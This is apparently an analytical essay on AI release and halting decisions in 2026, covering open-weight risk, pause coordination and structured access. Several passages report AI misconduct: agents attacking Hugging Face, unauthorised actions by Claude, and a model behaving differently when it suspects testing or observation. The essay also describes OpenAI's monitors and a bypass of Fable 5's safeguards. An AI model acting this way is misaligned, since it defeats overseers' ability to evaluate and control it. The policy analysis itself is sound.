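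Open models can also do damage without matching the best closed ones. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, using about $1,000 of computing. An attacker would still have to lure users to a malicious website, as Lambert pointed out. But this kind of attack doesn't require a model that can find unknown flaws, so a developer that watches only for a full substitute for its own model may overlook weaker models that can do damage.

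### Measuring the added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues that the danger of an open model is its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. An assessor first specifies the threat, then asks how serious it would be without the model and how well existing defences cope with it. The assessor then looks for evidence that the model makes things worse, asks how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not compared the risk with the model to the risk without it.

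The method would have given different answers at different times in 2026. In April, the marginal risk of publishing Mythos Preview's weights was large because no comparable model was available without safeguards. By September, the marginal risk of publishing a model only as good as GLM-5.3 was much smaller.

A weakness of the method is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 averaged 24.4 per cent and Kimi K3 32.2, while the leading US models averaged 76.2, according to The Decoder. Moonshot could have correctly said that publishing Kimi K3 added less than eight points to what anyone could already download. Starting from GLM-5.2, seven steps of that size would take open models past the leading US models, and the developer could say at each step that it had added very little.

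Glover told a story about this kind of reasoning. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The bandits later feel guilty, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers still lose their lunch. Glover concluded that when many people cause a harm together, each bears a share of it, even if each contribution is too small to notice.

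A developer can guard against this by keeping the baseline fixed, for example by comparing every release with the models available a year earlier. It could also estimate the combined effect of the releases it expects from the whole industry. Both approaches keep the useful part of the marginal-risk method, which is to avoid blaming a model for dangers that existed without it.

### Opposite conclusions from the same short lag

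People who favour wide release and people who favour restricted access both cite how quickly open models are catching up. Lawfare agreed in July with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that it was no longer possible to confine these abilities to benign users. Z.ai concluded that developers of open-source software and smaller security teams should have the tools too. OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers its cyber models to approved defenders. In November some security researchers complained that the programme's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

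Anthropic used its 6-to-12-month forecast to argue for giving selected defenders access quickly while keeping the model from everyone else. It made the forecast when it expanded Project Glasswing. At that time, it also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools eventually. AISI also saw the short lag as a reason for defenders to prepare at once. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observed that Z.ai's release made both sides of the debate about open weights more credible.

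Both sides can be right about the lag, because they disagree about what defenders can do with the time. A few months help a lot if the chosen defenders can fix software that everyone uses, but much less if most of the people at risk maintain their own systems and have no access to the model. Commey argues that a head start is useful only if defenders deploy their protections before attackers find a substitute for the model and before its public release.

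A developer that hurries to equip defenders because it expects rivals to catch up soon loses little if they turn out to be slow. If it publishes its weights on the same mistaken assumption, it gives attackers months of use they would not otherwise have had, and it cannot take the weights back. It is therefore reasonable to plan for a short lag when preparing defenders, but to demand strong evidence of one before releasing a model on the grounds that others will soon have it anyway.

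### Who withholding delays

Commey uses a simple probability model in which the lag differs for each group of people. It shows why withholding an AI model can hurt defenders.

Suppose the developer withholds a model, and a given group's chance of finding a substitute is constant over time, at a rate of λ per year. The group then waits 1/λ years on average, and the probability that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the developer releases the model, the group immediately gets a capability worth q. Release makes a difference at time t only if the group would otherwise still have no substitute, so the expected capability it adds at that time is q·e^(−λt).

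Commey's baseline gives these results after one year:

| Group | λ per year | Average wait for a substitute | Capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50q |
| Opportunists | close to 0 | very long | nearly all of q |

Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, distil one or buy access through intermediaries. Many defenders have neither the money nor the legal freedom to do so. Withholding a model therefore delays defenders longer than it delays these attackers, and releasing it benefits defenders more. This holds even when Commey assumes the capability is somewhat more useful for attack than defence, setting q at 1.10 for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders. Release then adds about 0.43 for the attackers and 0.47 for the defenders.

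Restrictions delayed some defenders in 2026. Mosk notes that independent researchers who hunt for flaws did not get Mythos Preview, and neither did the Chinese and Russian firms in his study. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' commands, so its team finished the analysis with Z.ai's open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. This single case is little evidence of how often defenders can use an open model as a substitute.

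These results do not settle whether to release the model, because release adds the most capability to opportunists, people who would misuse a capable model if it were easy to obtain but would not go to the trouble of finding a substitute. To compare the gains with the losses, multiply each group's added capability by the good or harm the group does with each unit of it. Suppose that a unit of capability lets defenders do as much good as it lets sophisticated attackers do harm, that q is the same for everyone, and that release has no other drawbacks. Defenders then gain 0.50q − 0.39q = 0.11q more than those attackers. Opportunists gain about q, so they would cancel that advantage if they did even 11 per cent as much harm per unit of capability as sophisticated attackers.

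The result also depends on how useful the capability is to each side. Commey gives an example in which sophisticated attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to the attackers. Release then adds more to the attackers after a year (0.68) than to the defenders (0.61). If attackers already have an adequate substitute, withholding the model does not deprive them of the capability. Withholding can then be worthwhile only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse, or enough lasting harm from weights that nobody can recall, to outweigh what defenders lose.

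The result also depends on the date chosen. After three months, with the same baseline rates, release still adds about 0.79q for sophisticated attackers and 0.84q for defenders, because few of either would have found a substitute yet. The claim that attackers will get the capability anyway may therefore be a poor argument about next month, even if it is a good one about next year.

Commey acknowledges that his rates are illustrative. He lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to get a substitute and how much harm opportunists would do. To test how much this matters, he ran a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 per cent, permanently controlled access in 18.3 per cent and open weights with minimal restrictions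 in 6.8 per cent. These shares depend on which assumptions Commey allowed, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. When he widened the range of assumptions, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3 per cent.

Commey's model also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. In 2026 the most important substitute was a published AI model, which became available to attackers and defenders on the same day. Commey's main result depends on a difference in waiting times, and such a release removes much of that difference. The outcome then depends on who can put the new model to use faster. His formula is more useful for identifying what to estimate than for forecasting.

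### When several developers can each decide

As more developers reach the same capability, the chance grows that one of them will mistakenly decide to release it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement, the action happens whenever the most optimistic of them favours it, even if the rest rightly think it harmful.

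Suppose five developers have equivalent models whose release would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging release safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases is 41 per cent. To reduce that risk to 10 per cent, each developer would have to cut its chance of error to about 2 per cent.

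This calculation assumes that the developers' errors are independent. They probably aren't, because the companies use many of the same tests and sometimes the same outside testers. If all five always erred together, the chance of a wrong release would be only 10 per cent. The true chance is likely to lie between that and the figure for independent errors. Developers also differ in how careful they are. If four had a 2 per cent chance of error and the fifth had 30 per cent, the chance of a wrong release would still be 35 per cent, so better judgement at the careful companies would barely help.

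Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people be less willing to act alone when any one of several could take the same action. A developer that wants to release a capability while others are holding it back should ask what they may have noticed that it has missed. Their restraint is only moderate evidence that release would be a mistake, since they may have commercial reasons for it. A developer also may not know who else has the capability. The advice applies most strongly to open weights, because a developer cannot take them back after release.

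The same arithmetic does not usually apply to halting. Suppose the model is safe and useful, and each of the five developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly holding it back. The public goes without it only if all five make that mistake, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent. A developer that halts needlessly may lose money and may fear being overtaken by less careful rivals, but others can still supply the capability. A developer with several close rivals therefore has a reason to lean towards caution when unsure.

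The risk reverses when everyone must agree, as Bostrom and his co-authors recognised. If five companies had to approve a shared tool for defenders and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, there would again be a 41 per cent chance that at least one would block it. Neither case applies to a developer with no close rival, as Anthropic appeared to be for a few weeks in April 2026. No other company could release the model by mistake or supply it to defenders, so a mistaken halt would have harmed defenders as much as a mistaken refusal by all five companies.

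## Deciding whether to halt, and what to halt

A developer that halts needlessly does little harm if rivals can supply the same capability, and more if nobody else can. That is the cost of a mistake, but the developer also needs a reason to halt in the first place. The usual argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can reverse some of the harms that a dangerous model may cause.
2. The developer's safeguards are not yet good enough for what the model can do.
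3. The developer can use extra time to improve them.

If all three are true, the developer should stop whatever activity risks the irreversible harm until its safeguards have caught up, unless the delay would do more harm than it prevents. Critics of halting mostly dispute the third premise or argue that delay does too much harm.

### Whether extra time helps

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to doubt the third premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that proposals to pause AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He compares slowing down then to study their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

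Extra time is usually worth less as a halt goes on, because the developer makes the easiest improvements first. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $10 billion loss, each week of work removes a quarter of the remaining risk, and each week of delay costs $20 million. The first week reduces the expected loss by $50 million, the second by $37.5 million, the third by about $28 million and the fourth by about $21 million. A fifth week would reduce it by only about $16 million, less than the delay costs, so the developer should end the halt after four weeks if the model is worth using with the remaining 0.6 per cent risk. If nobody does useful work during the halt, even the first week costs $20 million without reducing the risk.

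No developer knows these numbers precisely, but the example shows why a halt needs a specific task, such as isolating the training machines or blocking a known way around the filters. Without one, the developer cannot tell whether the halt is working or when to end it.

### Training, internal use and release

The argument applies differently to each activity. During reinforcement learning, a model may use tools. OpenAI regarded these training runs and internal use of its frontier models as its riskiest work because they can combine advanced abilities with access to sensitive systems and networks. A model could therefore do irreversible damage before training ends. Halting reinforcement learning prevents this directly and gives the developer time to build better isolation and monitoring.

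A model in pretraining mostly predicts text and has no tools, so it has little opportunity to attack anything. The main reason to halt pretraining is to postpone a more capable model, which could be dangerous in later training or if stolen. Halting pretraining is therefore useful if the developer expects its safeguards to be inadequate for the next model, but less useful if the problem is a model it already has.

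Halting internal use protects against a misaligned model that already exists. But a complete halt may be counterproductive, because researchers often need the dangerous model to find out what is wrong with it. OpenAI handled this in August 2026 by stopping the Astra work that did not meet its new security standard, then moving safety and alignment work into the more secure environments before other work.

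Internal use also matters because AI models help build their successors. Under its November plan, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. A developer can halt this use without stopping other internal work.

When the danger is misuse by customers, the right response is to halt release. A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it later, but cannot undo harm already done with it, such as an epidemic or a theft. The case for delay is therefore strongest when the filters are weak and the first serious misuse could be a disaster, as in biology.

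### What the developers halted in 2026

| When | What stopped | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment, for two weeks | Secure research environments and extend monitoring |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Test safeguards and alignment in smaller runs first |
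| From 7 August | OpenAI: internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | Contain a model with possibly Critical hacking ability |
| Summer | Anthropic: higher-risk practice environments, for several weeks | Respond to unauthorised actions by Claude |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Respond to its researchers' safety concerns |
| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, until January | Improve security and alignment |
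| 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Improve safeguards against misuse |

The summer halts were the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). The company used the two weeks to secure its research environments, test them with its own attacks, and monitor more of its work. Until then it had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools.

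The halt led to a lasting new monitoring system, in which detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitored.

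OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. When it released the model two days later, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Other defenders were to get access later through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

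It is less clear that the halt produced enough evidence about alignment. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A few weeks were enough to isolate computers and install monitors, but apparently not to find a reliable way to tell whether a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested.

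Amodei said that no incident had prompted the November delay, and smaller-scale research continued while the large run was on hold. Delaying before an incident is closer to what the argument for halting recommends, since a developer that waits for an accident risks a harmful one. Amodei thought that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable and equally misaligned. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such agents might take over huge numbers of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

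Some halts that year were involuntary. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that the government forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. These cases show that developers can withdraw or delay even their best models and stay in business, but they are poor evidence of whether a company will do so voluntarily.

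### Losing ground to less careful developers

A halt gives rivals time to catch up. If a less careful developer ends up with the best model in the world as a result, the halt will have made everyone less safe. Amodei's main concern is authoritarian states, which he says must not be allowed to build advanced AI first.

Amodei also argues that a leading company can get others to behave better, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits tell them. Amodei concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that staying ahead draws rivals into a race for more powerful AI as well as for better safety. Amodei accepts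 that a company in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one, so losing the lead would not end Anthropic's influence.

In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander made a more detailed case against halting alone. His essay *Against SURA* takes its name from "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the advice that careful companies should stop and their staff should quit even if rivals carry on. Alexander prefers a worldwide pause. If that fails, he wants the careful companies to build as large a lead as they can, pause together just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. They would release the result just before their rivals caught up. He thinks stopping now would give up this fallback for a small chance of a worldwide pause.

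In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that anyone who believes they are the responsible party can use the same reasoning. Two companies or countries may each race because they distrust the other, and each may have good grounds for thinking itself the more careful. He prefers strategies that would still work well if everyone adopted them. Alexander replies that he does want a bargain first and is only saying what to do if it fails (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). He accepts that the careful companies might not manage to pause together.

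Much then depends on how hard it is to make the AI safe. Alexander has said that a very good version of his second plan would have at least a 90 per cent chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Zvi records this exchange in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* and is unsure how likely the plan is to succeed. He points out that even a company with a workable method might fail to carry it out, given the mistakes the leading companies already make. He also rejects outright the excuse that someone else would build the dangerous thing anyway.

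A developer can test the objection by comparing the time it needs with the lead it has. It can halt briefly to fix a specific problem without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI, for example, could pause reinforcement learning for two weeks without much risk of losing a lead measured in months. But Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment, and in 2026 open-weight models were only about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. That gap covers only one ability, but if Amodei is right about the time needed, probably no developer has a large enough lead to halt for that long alone, so rivals would probably have to halt too.

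### Whether rivals might follow

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Suppose two developers each get 3 points if both halt and 1 if both continue. If only one halts, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Continuing earns a developer 4 points rather than 3 if its rival halts, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival continues. So both continue and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by halting together.

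The result changes if continuing alone is worth less than halting together. Suppose it is worth only 2 points, perhaps because an accident would also harm the company that caused it. Each developer then prefers to halt if the other does, but needs some assurance that the other will. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has expressed roughly this preference. In a January 2026 interview, replayed on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, he said he thought he would advocate a pause if every other company and country would join. His statement is weak evidence of that preference, because a company loses nothing by making a promise that depends on a condition it doesn't expect anyone to meet.

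A developer could test whether others would follow by halting for a limited time. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes this in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). A company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale research into more capable models. It would define the pause to suit its own teams and move the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It would resume training if other developers did not pause too. Irving thinks Alexander's objections fail against this kind of pause.

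The second set of points shows why a limited halt is easier to justify than an indefinite one. If neither developer halts, each gets 1 point. A developer that halts indefinitely gets 3 points if its rival follows and 0 if it doesn't. If the rival follows with probability q, the developer can expect 3q points, so halting is worthwhile only if q is above one third. If the developer instead plans to resume when its rival doesn't follow, and a failed attempt leaves it with 0.8 points, it can expect 3q + 0.8(1 − q), which is greater than 1 when q is above about 9 per cent. These payoffs are invented, but in general the less a developer loses from a failed attempt, the less confident it has to be that others will follow.

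One difficulty, according to Irving, is that a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really responded, and companies seldom act on such evidence. It could resume too soon because it missed a rival's quiet slowdown, or wait too long because it believed a rival's empty announcement. The company should therefore say before it halts what it would count as a response and when it will check for one.

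Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that someone on course to destroy the world must unconditionally take any chance to delay it, whatever anyone else does. This is persuasive if the developer's own model is the danger. It is less persuasive if stopping would cause a more reckless developer to reach the same point at about the same time, because then stopping would not produce the delay Häggström wants.

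### How much time a short halt buys

Critics on the other side complain that the halts of 2026 were too short to matter. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of Anthropic's November measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He reports that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

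The estimate is so low because it assumes Anthropic's other research continues. If researchers keep finding better methods while a training run waits, the run starts later but produces a better model, so the company recovers much of the lost time. A halt that also stopped the research would have a larger effect and cost the company more.

The 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research may gain more time, even though it looks like a smaller concession, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI was rapidly taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

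Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. He assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he called generous. He stressed that all the estimates were very uncertain.

Häggström did a simpler calculation for the 14-day wait. If AI needed six more generations to escape human control, and nobody made any progress during the waits, the gain would be 6 × 14 = 84 days. That is three times Lifland's four weeks, though the two men were measuring the time to different events. Häggström considered even 84 days far too little, and the figure is closer to an upper limit, since researchers can keep working with their older models during each wait.

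These estimates are a good reason not to treat a short training delay as a slowdown of AI, but they are a weaker objection to halting for a specific repair. OpenAI could benefit from its two-week pause without postponing the next generation of AI, because the pause only had to stop risky work until better monitors were running. Even a repair can take longer than expected, though. Dan Shipper, head of the media company Every, told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026) that researchers were worried because the problem had turned out to be more widespread and longer-lasting than they first thought.

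A short halt can also serve as practice. Lifland made this point about the 14-day wait, which he supported as an experiment. A company that has tried a halt before an emergency will know more about which projects it has to stop, how staff get around the rules and what useful work they can do instead.

### What defenders and others lose

A halt keeps the model from people who would use it for good. When OpenAI announced the restrictions on Astra, it also said that models with advanced hacking skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Halting the whole model delays that help, and the delay does more harm if attackers already have a substitute.

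This objection is strongest against a halt to release, and a developer can partly answer it by giving defenders access while everyone else waits. It applies less to a halt in training, because defenders keep the models they already have, which Rodriguez argues people are nowhere near using fully. But a new model may find flaws that older ones miss, so a long training halt could still leave defenders worse off, especially if attackers' models continued to improve.

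Delay also does harm outside security. Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI does bring such cures sooner, some people will die because of a long pause. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, give this as a reason not to slow AI lightly. They recommend preparing now to slow down later if the risks of AI that builds better AI turn out to be serious, and choosing preparations that would do little harm if those risks proved exaggerated.

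Some people fear that AI development would never recover from a pause. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that recent progress depends on a surge of investment, and that a pause would frighten investors away, after which AI would advance only as fast as computer chips improve. Wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people are very unlikely to abandon such a useful technology for good, and that stopping dangerous AI in time is far more important than preventing that.

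The halts of 2026 support Grace a little, since OpenAI restarted its largest run and released Astra within weeks. But they were too short to show how investors would react to an industry-wide halt of several years. A developer considering a pause of a few weeks can reasonably ignore the danger of a permanent one, but governments negotiating a long pause should plan how it would end.

### Whether a promise to halt holds

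Developers face the most pressure to break a promise when keeping it would hurt them most. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, dropped the company's 2023 promise to pause training. According to Fortune, OpenAI had promised to pause development of any model that reached its Critical threshold until it had suitable safeguards. In August, OpenAI went slightly further than its promise by stopping some Astra work before it was sure the model had reached the threshold.

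OpenAI's promise has an exception, however. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 the company changed its framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. That makes sense if one company's strict safeguards no longer reduce the danger once everyone can use the rival's model. But it makes every company's caution depend on the least careful one, and the pressure to use the exception will be strongest when rivals are close.

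There are reasonable arguments for such flexibility. A company that fixes its conditions years ahead has to guess which tests and safeguards will exist. If it guesses badly, it may have to stop a harmless model, or it may continue with a dangerous one that its rules don't cover. A strict promise also gives staff an incentive to interpret the tests generously so they never have to keep it. If only one company makes the promise, keeping it may simply give its competitors the lead.

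If a company's commitment to halt is flexible, outsiders cannot tell when it should have stopped. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects the company to notice this, or to act on it if it did. The promise means little unless the company says what would convince it that it could not build AI safely.

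In June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* that the company wanted people to discuss an option it was unlikely ever to take, and that it gave up nothing by talking about it. Anthropic's November delay is evidence against his view, because the company postponed a major training run and held back products. But Lifland estimates that the training delay hardly slowed AI, so Marcus's doubts about a real pause remain reasonable.

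A company can keep the flexibility to correct a bad rule without making its promise to halt meaningless. It could commit to halting a named activity under stated conditions, and depart from that rule only after publishing its reasons and an outside evaluator's opinion.

### Halting together

If developers halt together, each has less reason to fear losing ground. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for this in *Coordinated Pausing*. It has five steps:

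1. Developers or others test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability and put suitable precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The third step addresses the fear of falling behind rivals. Today, a company that discovers a danger may lose customers by admitting it while its rivals continue. If they have to pause too, it loses less by being honest. But rivals need enough information to know which work to stop, and that information could help a careless company develop the dangerous capability itself. Rivals might also suspect that the leader had declared a danger to protect its position, so someone they all trust has to check the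 tests.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the simplest, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests every participant's models. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and pauses. OpenAI's handling of Astra resembled the first two steps of the voluntary version. OpenAI also made its concerns public on 7 August and, as Axios reported, told the US government that it planned to delay release. But no agreement required any other developer to stop related work.

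In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions needed to slow frontier AI deliberately. They warned that AI research was close to being automated, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone.

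The signatories asked for preparations for a possible slowdown, not for an immediate slowdown. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defends this as necessary because companies and governments that wait until they need a slowdown may be unable to coordinate one. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which shows how widely people in the industry accept the problem, but the companies gave up very little by supporting preparations. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the letter, warned that the plan would work only if it were international and that a badly run version could make things worse.

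Amodei went further in September. He had become convinced that developers must slow down, both because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help.
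3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support for the plan, and OpenAI said it would admit evaluators too. These commitments had some force because outsiders with real access can embarrass a company, but neither required a company to slow down.

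#### Verification

A company that halts needs to know whether its rivals have halted too. A rival could announce a pause but keep training under another name, or stop one large run and use the computers for many small experiments. Embedded evaluators could watch for this by talking to staff and checking how a company uses its computers. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not yet given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

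The participants also have to agree on what they are slowing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country or worldwide. Nathan Lambert told ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that he doubts anyone can measure the frontier well enough for this, though he still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause.

Lifland favours a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could probably measure computing power more easily than they could judge whether a model's safeguards were adequate, but they would still have to distinguish research from customer use. A cap would also limit safety research unless that research were exempt, and if it were, companies might relabel other work as safety research.

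#### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products, because such agreements usually harm customers. A joint pause by AI developers could look like a cartel even if their motive was safety. Alaga and Schuett identified this as an important obstacle, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

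The legal risk depends on the form of the pause. Companies that secretly agreed on release dates would face much more risk than companies that followed a public safety rule set by a regulator. Irving's proposal may also carry less risk, because a company that halts alone and waits for others to respond doesn't need an agreement with anyone. That is another advantage of starting with a limited halt, although a company would still need legal advice before announcing that it would resume unless its competitors stopped.

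#### China

A pause by American companies alone would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Opponents often treat this as an objection to any pause, including one that China joins. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirises this confusion in an imaginary dialogue, in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause with China while his opponent keeps attacking a pause by America alone. The supporter argues that China has the stronger incentive to agree because it is behind, and that each country could monitor the other's data centres, much as countries already monitor nuclear weapons.

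Neither government welcomed Amodei's plan. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins at AI wins, and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". China had some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei wanted to keep US export controls on chips while asking for cooperation on safety. That month the two governments did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. The hotline might help them manage an accident, but it does not let either check what the other is training.

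Amodei and Lifland disagree about what to do in the meantime. Amodei thinks the US should slow down without giving up its lead. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than that lead could last, so an agreement with China is probably essential. He would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, the US would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. This is Irving's limited halt applied to countries, and it has the same weakness, because the US would have to judge from incomplete evidence whether China was negotiating in good faith or using the time to catch up.

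## Releasing under restrictions

A developer that decides against a halt, or has ended one, can release the model but keep its dangerous abilities from most people. The argument for this is that the developer can block the worst uses while preserving most of the benefits, learn from each stage of release, and withdraw access to a model it hosts.

The idea of releasing a model under restrictions predates the models of 2026. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, credit Toby Shevlane with proposing structured access, in which a developer offers a model through an interface it controls so that it can enforce rules, watch for abuse and cut people off. They add that a host can slow down heavy users, update its safeguards or retire the model. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* places this kind of access on a scale from fully closed to fully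 open, where each step toward openness gives up some control.

In June, export controls made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone discovered a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July with a new filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

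It is hard to block a model's worst uses without losing the good ones. In one test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to predict how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The model did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A filter cannot reliably distinguish the two purposes from the request alone, so the developer has to block both or find out who is asking.

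### Lists, identity checks and guarded versions

Anthropic chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. The first partners in Project Glasswing included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). With a short list, a developer can examine each member and ask how it will protect its access. But organisations the developer did not think of have no obvious way to qualify. By June, the list had grown to roughly 200, and Anthropic was planning a programme that security organisations could apply to.

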